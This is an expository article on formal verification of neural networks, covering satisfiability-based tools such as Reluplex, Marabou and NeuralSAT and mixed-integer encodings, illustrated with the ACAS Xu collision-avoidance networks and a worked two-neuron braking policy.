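# Neural network verifiers and their use for checking the robustness of policy networks

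## What a verifier is asked to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to determine whether the condition holds for every input in the set. A run ends with a proof, an input that breaks the condition, or no answer. The earliest verifiers could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised that to 300 units on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Verifier developers have held a yearly competition since 2020, and the report on the latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), ranks thirteen tools.

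Verifiers can check policy networks, which are neural networks that map an observed state to an action or to a score for each action. A policy network may steer a car or advise a pilot, and it works from sensor readings that are always slightly wrong. Whoever deploys it wants to know whether a small error in the readings can change the action.

### Networks that choose actions

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes its results on to the next. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe a layer as two operations in a row. The layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b:

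z = Wx + b

It then applies an activation function to each entry of z. The usual one in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit),

h = ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which lets a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer often has no activation function, so that its outputs can take either sign. Training determines W and b; by the time a verifier receives the network, they are fixed numbers.

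ReLUs make verification hard. A chain of affine maps is itself affine, and an affine function over a box takes its smallest value at a corner, which can be found from the signs of its coefficients. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero but bends at zero, so a ReLU network is piecewise affine, and its minimum can lie inside the box, where pieces meet. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1 equals |x| − 0.1, which is 0.9 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 but negative near the centre. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks in general is NP-complete.

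According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), a policy network can output action values, action probabilities or control commands. With values or probabilities, the policy typically takes the action with the highest number. An exception is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid an intruder, which chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each of its 45 networks, which Katz and colleagues checked, takes five numbers (the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong left". A control policy outputs the control signal itself, such as a torque or a steering angle, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes as u = π(x).

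### What tests and failed attacks leave open

People usually check a policy by running it many times. When the inputs are real numbers, testing cannot cover every case, because there are infinitely many untested states between any two tested ones. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that even this cannot prove that the networks are free of faulty behaviour.

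Random testing can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. With random starting poses, a tester would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. When the team used random testing to rank 50 versions of the agent, 36 never failed, so the test could not tell those 36 apart. As a general rule, they say, confidence in a failure rate below p takes at least 1/p episodes. Even then, the test only measures how often the policy fails under the tester's choice of situations, and can't rule out that some particular state makes it fail.

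A high average return is also a poor guide to whether a policy is safe. *VESPA* (2026), which studied decision-tree policies rather than neural networks, examined six policies with near-maximal average return and could not verify one of them as safe over 200 steps, although all six passed over 10 steps.

An adversarial attack starts from an allowed input and changes it in small steps that bring the network closer to a wrong output. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient to choose each step and moves the input back into the allowed set if it leaves. Robotics researchers call this kind of search falsification, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it as easier than verification because the search need not be exhaustive. A successful attack proves that the network fails on an allowed input, but an unsuccessful one does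 not rule out failures on inputs it did not try.

PGD does miss misclassified inputs in practice. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often this happens on classifiers of handwritten digits, where they could compute the exact answer. On one network, with each pixel free to move by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD found a misclassified version of 39.22% of the test images, while the true figure was 48.98%. The gap was much smaller on a network of the same design that was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 and tested at that size, where PGD found 4.11% and the true figure was 4.38%.

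For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted failure that an attack could find, using PGD with 1000 restarts and 5000 steps as well as a mixed suite of other attacks, which left 206. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly, so the regions of failure are extremely thin compared with the allowed changes of 0.5 and 0.2. Because the networks were trained to contain hidden failures, the 206 cases don't indicate how often such failures occur in ordinary networks, but they do show that a very strong attack can find nothing in a set that contains a failure.

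### Properties, perturbation sets and margins

A verifier is asked to prove a property, which is a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's outputs must meet for all of them. Liu and colleagues write this as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where f is the network, X is the input set and Y is the set of outputs that meet the condition. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. In one property for ACAS Xu, X is a range of encounters with the intruder directly ahead, and the network must not advise "clear of conflict" in any of them.

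For robustness, X is the perturbation set: the inputs that count as possible distortions of a given state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define it for a policy as a set B(s) of observations that may reach the policy when the true state is s. Only the observation moves. A car with a faulty GPS reading is still where it is, but it plans its route from somewhere else and may hit a wall. The usual choice of B(s) is a box in which each coordinate may be off by up to ε, independently of the others:

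B(s) = { x : |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The box is appealing partly because it is convenient, since linear inequalities describe it exactly. Using a single ε assumes that the coordinates are on comparable scales, which is not true of metres and radians until someone rescales them.

The output condition is that the chosen action stays on top. Let a* be the action that the policy chooses at s, and let f_a(x) be the score of action a when the policy observes x. The margin over a rival a is the score of the chosen action minus the score of the rival, f_a*(x) − f_a(x). The choice is unchanged while every margin stays positive. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which Zhou and colleagues count as a failure. The robustness question is then about one number:

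Is the minimum of f_a*(x) − f_a(x), over all x in B(s) and all rivals a, greater than zero?

The minimum exists because a ReLU network is a continuous function and the box is closed and bounded. If there are several rival actions, a verifier can check them together or run a separate query for each. When the policy chooses the action with the lowest score, as in ACAS Xu, the two terms swap places.

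Many other properties can be expressed the same way. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the standard method of adding a layer that computes a single number, which is positive exactly when the network satisfies the property. For example, if a control signal u must stay below a limit c, that number is c − u.

Robustness and safety are different properties, though they can overlap. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with a laser range finder has an obstacle straight ahead and can go forward, left or right. The allowed inputs form a box around that sensor reading, and the safety condition is that at least one of "left" and "right" scores higher than "forward" for every input in the box. A policy that switches between left and right within the box still passes, because either turn is acceptable. A policy that picks "forward"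 across the whole box is robust but fails the condition, because it drives into the obstacle.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

Proving the property requires different evidence from refuting it. Each input that a tester evaluates gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, and a single value at or below zero refutes the property. A proof requires a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole set. A crude bound of 0.01 proves the property as well as the exact minimum would, but evaluating points, however many, does not by itself produce such a bound.

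A verifier returns one of three answers: proved, a counterexample, or unknown. Unknown may mean that the verifier ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose to decide. Many tools print "UNSAT" instead of "proved" because they search for an input that violates the property, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. "UNSAT" means that no such input exists, so the property holds, while "SAT" means that the tool found a counterexample.

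A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that samples a million points and returns "proved" when they all pass is unsound, even if it is rarely wrong.

Incompleteness usually comes from a deliberate approximation. The verifier replaces the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on X with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If every output in the larger set meets the condition, the property holds. If some output does not, it may be one that the network never produces, and the verifier has to refine its approximation or give up. Complete verifiers reason about the exact set, which takes longer. With a time limit, they also leave some queries unanswered, as Tjeng and colleagues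 note, but extending the limit lets them answer more.

The competition's scoring suggests how the field weighs these faults. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Nobody knows the true answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the one that reports a violation to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it.

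### A policy with two neurons

A network small enough to work through by hand already poses the full question. Its state has two coordinates, x1 and x2, and it chooses between "brake" and "continue". There is one hidden layer with two neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2/2 and z2 = x1 − x2/2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

The score of "brake" is h1 + 1.2 and the score of "continue" is h2. The margin of "brake" over its only rival is therefore

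m(x) = h1 − h2 + 1.2.

At the nominal state (0, 0), both neurons output zero and the scores are 1.2 and 0, so the policy brakes with a margin of 1.2. If each coordinate of the observation may be off by up to ε = 1, the perturbation set is the square in which x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1. The verifier must determine whether the minimum of h1 − h2 + 1.2 over that square is positive.

A tester might begin with a few points:

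| Observed state (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The policy brakes at every point in the table. But the margin drops from 1.2 to 0.7 at (0, −1), and the table does not rule out a negative margin elsewhere in the square. Both z1 and z2 can be negative or positive within the square, so neither ReLU reduces to a linear function.

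Three families of methods can settle the question. Satisfiability solvers, such as Reluplex and its successors, search for a counterexample. They treat the network, the square and the condition m(x) ≤ 0 as a single list of constraints, and either find input and neuron values that satisfy all of them or show that none exist. Mixed-integer programming expresses the question as an optimisation problem, such as minimising m(x), and solves it with a general-purpose optimiser. Each ReLU whose input could fall on either side of zero gets a variable restricted to 0 or 1. Bound propagation with branch and bound first approximates the minimum margin by passing guaranteed lower and upper bounds through the layers. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is not positive, the method splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each of them again.

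## Reluplex and other satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the formula true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the same for formulas that also contain other constraints, such as linear inequalities over real numbers. A verification query can be written as such a formula, with the inputs and the neuron values as the unknowns, and any solution is a counterexample.

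The ReLUs make this slow. An ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. The neuron is either active, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once the solver has made every choice, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve. But n neurons allow 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex (the name joins "ReLU" and "simplex") to postpone these choices as long as possible, hoping to avoid most of them.

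### Starting with the linear part

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for its input and h for its output. At first it treats them as unrelated, except that h cannot be negative. In the braking policy, a counterexample needs h1 − h2 + 1.2 ≤ 0. With g as a name for h2 − h1, the linear part of the query is

z1 = x1 + x2/2

z2 = x1 − x2/2

g = h2 − h1

with the bounds −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 and g ≥ 1.2. The ReLU part consists of the two pairs h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2).

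The simplex method is a standard algorithm for linear programming. It finds values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds, or shows that none exist. It keeps the equations satisfied throughout and changes the variables' values to try to meet the bounds. At each step, it expresses some variables in terms of the others, as the equations above express z1, z2 and g in terms of x1, x2, h1 and h2. It can change the variables on the right-hand side directly, and the equations then determine those on the left.

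If a variable on the left is out of bounds, the method searches its equation for a variable on the right that can change, within its own bounds, in the direction that would fix this. It then rearranges the equation so that the two variables swap places, which is called a pivot, and sets the out-of-bounds variable to the bound it violated. This may push other variables out of bounds, which the method corrects in the same way. If no variable on the right can change in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution.

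Reluplex adds a repair step. When every variable is within its bounds but some pair breaks the ReLU rule, Reluplex changes either z or h so that the pair agrees, and then goes back to fixing bounds. A run on the braking policy could begin like this:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | g | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | g is below 1.2 |
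| Raise h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | h2 should be 0 |
| Raise z2 to match h2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | h1 should be 0.8 |
| Lower z1 to match h1 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | x2 is below −1 |

With a larger perturbation set, say ε = 1.5, the last row would be a valid counterexample because both ReLU pairs agree and the two actions tie. Reluplex would have found it without splitting any neurons. With ε = 1, x2 must go back up to −1. Since z2 − z1 = −x2, the two neuron inputs can then differ by at most 1, while their outputs must differ by at least 1.2. Every repair of one pair therefore breaks the other or pushes a variable out of bounds, so the repairs would never end.

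### Splitting a neuron when repairs keep failing

To guarantee that the search ends, Reluplex counts the repairs of each pair and splits the neuron when the count reaches a limit. Katz and colleagues set the limit at 5 after some experimenting. A split replaces the query with two, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and each can be split again. If any branch yields a solution, the search stops with a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

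Suppose Reluplex splits on neuron 2 first in the braking policy. If neuron 2 is inactive, then h2 = 0 and g = −h1, which is at most 0. A counterexample would need 0 ≥ 1.2, which is impossible, so Reluplex closes this branch.

If neuron 2 is active, then h2 = x1 − x2/2, and Reluplex may go on to split neuron 1:

- With neuron 1 active as well, g = (x1 − x2/2) − (x1 + x2/2) = −x2, so a counterexample needs −x2 ≥ 1.2.
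- With neuron 1 inactive, h1 = 0 and x1 + x2/2 ≤ 0. This gives x1 ≤ −x2/2, so g = x1 − x2/2 is at most −x2, and a counterexample again needs −x2 ≥ 1.2.

Since x2 cannot go below −1, both branches fail. No counterexample exists, and the policy brakes at every observation in the square. This shows that the margin is always positive, but it does not give the margin's smallest value.

In the worst case, Reluplex splits every neuron and solves each resulting linear problem. This is slow but always finishes, so the method is complete as well as sound in exact arithmetic. The actual program uses floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but weakens the guarantee.

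### Tightening bounds along the way

Reluplex can often determine whether a neuron is active or inactive without splitting it into two cases, by deriving new bounds from the equations. Rearranging g = h2 − h1 gives h2 = g + h1. Since g is at least 1.2 and h1 is at least 0, h2 is at least 1.2. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so neuron 2 must be active in any counterexample.

Since h2 ≥ 1.2, neuron 2 is active, so z2 is also at least 1.2. Because x1 = z2 + x2/2 and x2 ≥ −1, x1 is at least 0.7. Then z1 = x1 + x2/2 is at least 0.2, so neuron 1 must be active too. With both neurons active, g = −x2 ≤ 1, which contradicts g ≥ 1.2. Bound tightening therefore proves the property without any splits.

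Larger networks do need splits, but bound tightening still reduces the number required. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, tightening determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Tightening takes time, so they tightened one variable's bounds after every pivot and ran a more thorough pass over all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

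Tightening bounds can also show which split led to a contradiction. Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the conflicting bounds follow from the fifth split, the last three did not contribute to the contradiction, and Reluplex can undo them all at once.

### Why the worst case stays exponential

Every known algorithm takes exponential time on some networks, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and if the problem is at least as hard as any other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way.

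A list of which neurons are active is a suitable certificate, because it turns every ReLU into linear constraints, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange gave this argument in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). It was meant to replace one by Katz and colleagues, who had used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that its coordinates can be written in reasonable space. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) later supplied the missing bound. It also follows from Sälzer and Lange's argument that the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the number of inputs.

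To show that the problem is hard, Katz and colleagues built logical formulas out of ReLUs. They started from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes at least one of the three true in every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 it computes

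y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output is the sum of these values. With n clauses, the output can reach n only if every clause is true, so a verifier that can decide whether the output reaches n can also solve 3-SAT.

However, an input set described by linear constraints cannot be limited to 0 and 1. It has to include everything in between, and if every input is ½, every clause value is 1 whatever the formula says. The proof therefore needs an extra piece of network that rules out intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange found that the piece in the original proof does not do this, because its output stays within the permitted range for every input between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

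ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this part of the proof separately in an extended version of their paper, so the theorem stands. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so a simple architecture does not help in the worst case.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

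The ACAS Xu networks were a realistic test because they were candidates for use on aircraft. The system's original policy was a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. The 45 networks that replace it take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

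Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about whether a given output can reach a given value. All eight had solutions, and each solver had four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Gurobi, since the encoding used the same very large constant for every neuron instead of bounds computed for each one.

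The main experiment covered ten properties of the policy. The times below are totals over all the networks in a row.

| Property | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 109.6 (proofs) | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 0.1 and 22.9 | 88,388 and 284,515 |
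| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
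| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted on 1 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The running time depends heavily on the size of the input set. Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network to check Property 3, which covers a narrow range of encounters, with the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. It never finished Property 7, which allows every angle and any distance up to 60,760 feet. Still, the searches stayed far from the worst case of 300 nested splits. The table averages the maximum depth of nested splits over the networks in each row, and the highest average was 69.

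The team had to judge whether the refuted properties revealed real faults. It accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

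The team also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and five values of ε. At one input, Reluplex found a change of advisory within ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds, and proved in about 10 minutes that there was none within 0.025. The smallest ε that allows a change at that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and more queries could narrow the range. At another input, the advisory never changed, but the proof took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and 4 hours at 0.1. One reason for the slowdown is that more neurons are unstable over a larger box, so the solver has more cases to consider.

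The team could guarantee robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks. They placed two copies of a network side by side and required that similar inputs always give similar outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small box of inputs.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, but over several years its developers replaced most of the original method. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting verifier, which still searches for a counterexample by splitting neurons but works differently between splits.

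For each ReLU with input z and output h, Marabou 2.0 adds a variable a = h − z, which is never negative because a ReLU's output is never below its input. The solver can then make the neuron active just by setting the upper bound of a to zero, or inactive by setting the upper bound of h to zero. It no longer has to add equations when it splits, or restore a saved copy of them when it backtracks, and this cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

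The extra constraint also saves a split in the braking policy. When neuron 2 is active, g = z2 − h1. Since h1 ≥ z1, g is at most z2 − z1, which equals −x2 and cannot exceed 1. The solver can therefore close this branch without splitting on neuron 1.

Marabou 2.0 also has a new default repair procedure called DeepSoI. Reluplex repairs one pair at a time and can undo an earlier repair. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the pairs and tries to reduce the total to zero, which would give a counterexample. If this fails, the solver splits the neuron that it estimates to have the largest effect on the total. At every new branch, Marabou also recomputes bounds for the whole network, layer by layer, which settles more neurons than tightening one equation at a time.

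Marabou can divide a query into independent parts to run on several processors. By default, it divides the input box if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on neurons. Dividing the box suits policies like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but is impractical for images because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, allowing one processor core and one hour for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 megabytes to 57. The new version also accepts more than ten types of non-linear function, whereas the first version accepted only ReLU and maximum. It can also produce proofs that a separate program checks.

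The broader input format has allowed people to check policies that are not plain feed-forward networks, such as Decima, a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. People used Marabou to check whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that they could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and found violations for some.

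### Learning from failed cases

When a branch fails, a solver can move on to the next one, but it may reach the same contradiction again in another part of the search. Modern SAT solvers avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning. They identify which choices caused the contradiction and add a clause to the formula that forbids that combination.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, brought this technique to verification with a tool called NeuralSAT. They argue that Reluplex lost much of the benefit of modern SAT solving by moving the choices about neurons from the logical formula to the arithmetic part of the solver. NeuralSAT gives each neuron a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false otherwise. It sets one variable at a time, and after each choice it uses linear programming and bounds on the outputs to check whether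 a counterexample is still possible. If the bounds also show that another neuron must be active, or must be inactive, NeuralSAT sets that neuron's variable without a split.

An example from the paper shows how a new clause arises. Suppose that NeuralSAT made neuron 5 inactive at its third choice and neuron 1 active at its sixth, and that the clauses it already has say the following:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
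- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

The sixth choice makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active in turn, which violates the last clause. The contradiction traces back to two choices, neuron 1 active and neuron 5 inactive, so the new clause is "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". NeuralSAT then returns to its third choice, skipping the fourth and fifth, which did not contribute to the contradiction. Neuron 5 is still inactive there, so the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive.

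Shorter clauses are more useful because they rule out more combinations of active and inactive neurons. In a network with n neurons, a clause about c of them rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ combinations, so removing a neuron from the clause doubles the number it rules out. In the braking policy, suppose that a solver tries neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. The resulting contradiction, 0 ≥ 1.2, does not depend on neuron 1. A clause that named both neurons would rule out only this combination, whereas the clause "neuron 2 is active" also rules out the combination in which both are inactive.

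NeuralSAT sometimes abandons its search and starts again with a different order of choices, keeping the clauses it has learned. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 hard problems with image classifiers, allowing up to three restarts, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 of the problems with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the effect of adding restarts to clause learning, not the effect of clause learning alone. The researchers expect that restarts would do little for a verifier that doesn't learn clauses, since it would only repeat its work in another order, but they didn't test this.

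The same paper gives an idea of how much solvers had improved on ACAS Xu. The benchmark uses the ten properties from 2017 but now applies the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. NeuralSAT and a 2021 version of Marabou each solved 184 with a limit of 15 minutes per query, though on a 64-core machine. On the larger image networks, Marabou did not work at all, while NeuralSAT solved most of the queries. NeuralSAT still entered the 2026 competition, but Marabou is not on Ladner and colleagues' list of tools.

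Marabou's developers have since added their own clause learning. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, and derives each clause from the proof that a branch is impossible. For linear constraints, such a proof is a weighted sum of the constraints that gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.2. The clause can leave out any choice about a neuron that the sum does not use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) had suggested this use for its method of removing unneeded steps from Marabou's proofs.

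Clauses from one query can also be useful in later ones. A search for the largest safe ε checks one box after another, and Reluplex started each check from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved that a combination of neuron states that is impossible for one set of inputs is also impossible for any subset. A verifier can therefore reuse its clauses when ε shrinks, but not when it grows, because a larger box contains inputs that the earlier query did not cover. Reusing clauses this way in Marabou made the team's three test applications, including the search for the largest safe ε, up to 1.9 times as fast.

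## Verification by mixed-integer programming

Reluplex proved only that the braking policy's margin stays positive over the square. Mixed-integer programming can also find the margin's smallest value there. A linear program is the problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Here, those variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each neuron is active. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can solve both kinds of program.

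Several groups had used mixed-integer programming to verify neural networks before Tjeng and colleagues built MIPVerify, which was much faster because it gave the solver a better formulation of the problem.

### Encoding a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u for every input in the perturbation set. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and the constraint is just h = z. If u is at most 0, the constraint is h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above it, needs a variable a that is either 0 or 1. It also needs four inequalities:

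h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The ReLU h = max(0, z), with l ≤ z ≤ u, can be encoded with a binary variable a and four inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). If a = 0, the first and third inequalities give h = 0, the second requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes l ≤ z, which already holds. If a = 1, the second and fourth give h = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes z ≤ u, which also already holds. These two cases are the two halves of the ReLU, and at z = 0 either value of a works.

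Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several inputs v₁ to vₘ, need one such variable per input. The output y must satisfy y ≥ vᵢ for every i. Exactly one of the aᵢ equals 1, and

y ≤ vᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lower bound of vᵢ and Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. For the input with aᵢ = 1 this gives y = vᵢ. For the rest, the right-hand side is large enough to have no effect. The verifier can drop any input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues use the same constraints to pick out the highest-scoring rival in the output layer, so rivals that can never come out on top drop out before the search begins.

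### The exact minimum of the braking policy

In the braking policy, z1 = x1 + x2/2 and z2 = x1 − x2/2 both range from −1.5 to 1.5 over the square. With l = −1.5 and u = 1.5, each neuron's last two constraints are h ≤ 1.5a and h ≤ z + 1.5(1 − a). The solver minimises h1 − h2 + 1.2. There are four combinations of a1 and a2:

| a1 | a2 | Margin | Smallest value | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | (0, 0) |
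| 1 | 0 | z1 + 1.2 | 1.2 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 − z2 | 0.2 | (0.5, −1) |
| 1 | 1 | x2 + 1.2 | 0.2 | (1, −1) |

The exact minimum margin is therefore 0.2. At (1, −1), for instance, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 1.5. The policy brakes everywhere in the square, but its minimum margin there is a sixth of its margin at the nominal state.

If the constant 1.2 were 0.9, the margin at (1, −1) would be 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.9 = −0.1. The policy would continue instead of braking, and the solver would return that point as a counterexample.

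The encoding is exact only if l and u are valid bounds, a condition that *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states in its proof. If a faulty program supplied u = 0.8 for neuron 2 in the version with the constant 0.9, the constraints would exclude (1, −1), because z2 is 1.5 there. The smallest remaining margin would be at least −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, so the solver would report a false property as proved. Rounding errors inside the solver can also cause wrong answers.

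### Why the bounds decide the running time

An integer solver uses relaxations to avoid checking most of the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program. This program's minimum can't be higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the solver picks a variable, splits the problem into a = 0 and a = 1, and solves a linear program for each half.

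Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give a direct proof of what the relaxation does to a single neuron. The output may now lie anywhere in a triangle, above both 0 and z and below the straight line

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the braking policy this line is h ≤ (z + 1.5)/2. The relaxed minimum of the margin is −0.05, at (0.5, −1), where the linear program sets h2 to 1.25 although neuron 2 would actually output 1. A negative minimum doesn't prove the property, so the solver splits on a2. The margin is at least 1.2 when a2 = 0 and at least 0.2 when a2 = 1, so the solver proves the property without splitting on neuron 1.

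Now suppose the verifier had used −10 and 10 as bounds for both neurons. These bounds are valid, and the exact minimum is still 0.2, but the relaxed minimum drops from −0.05 to −4.3. In a larger network, with looser relaxations, the solver can close fewer branches early. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds a binary variable, and they loosen the bounds in later layers.

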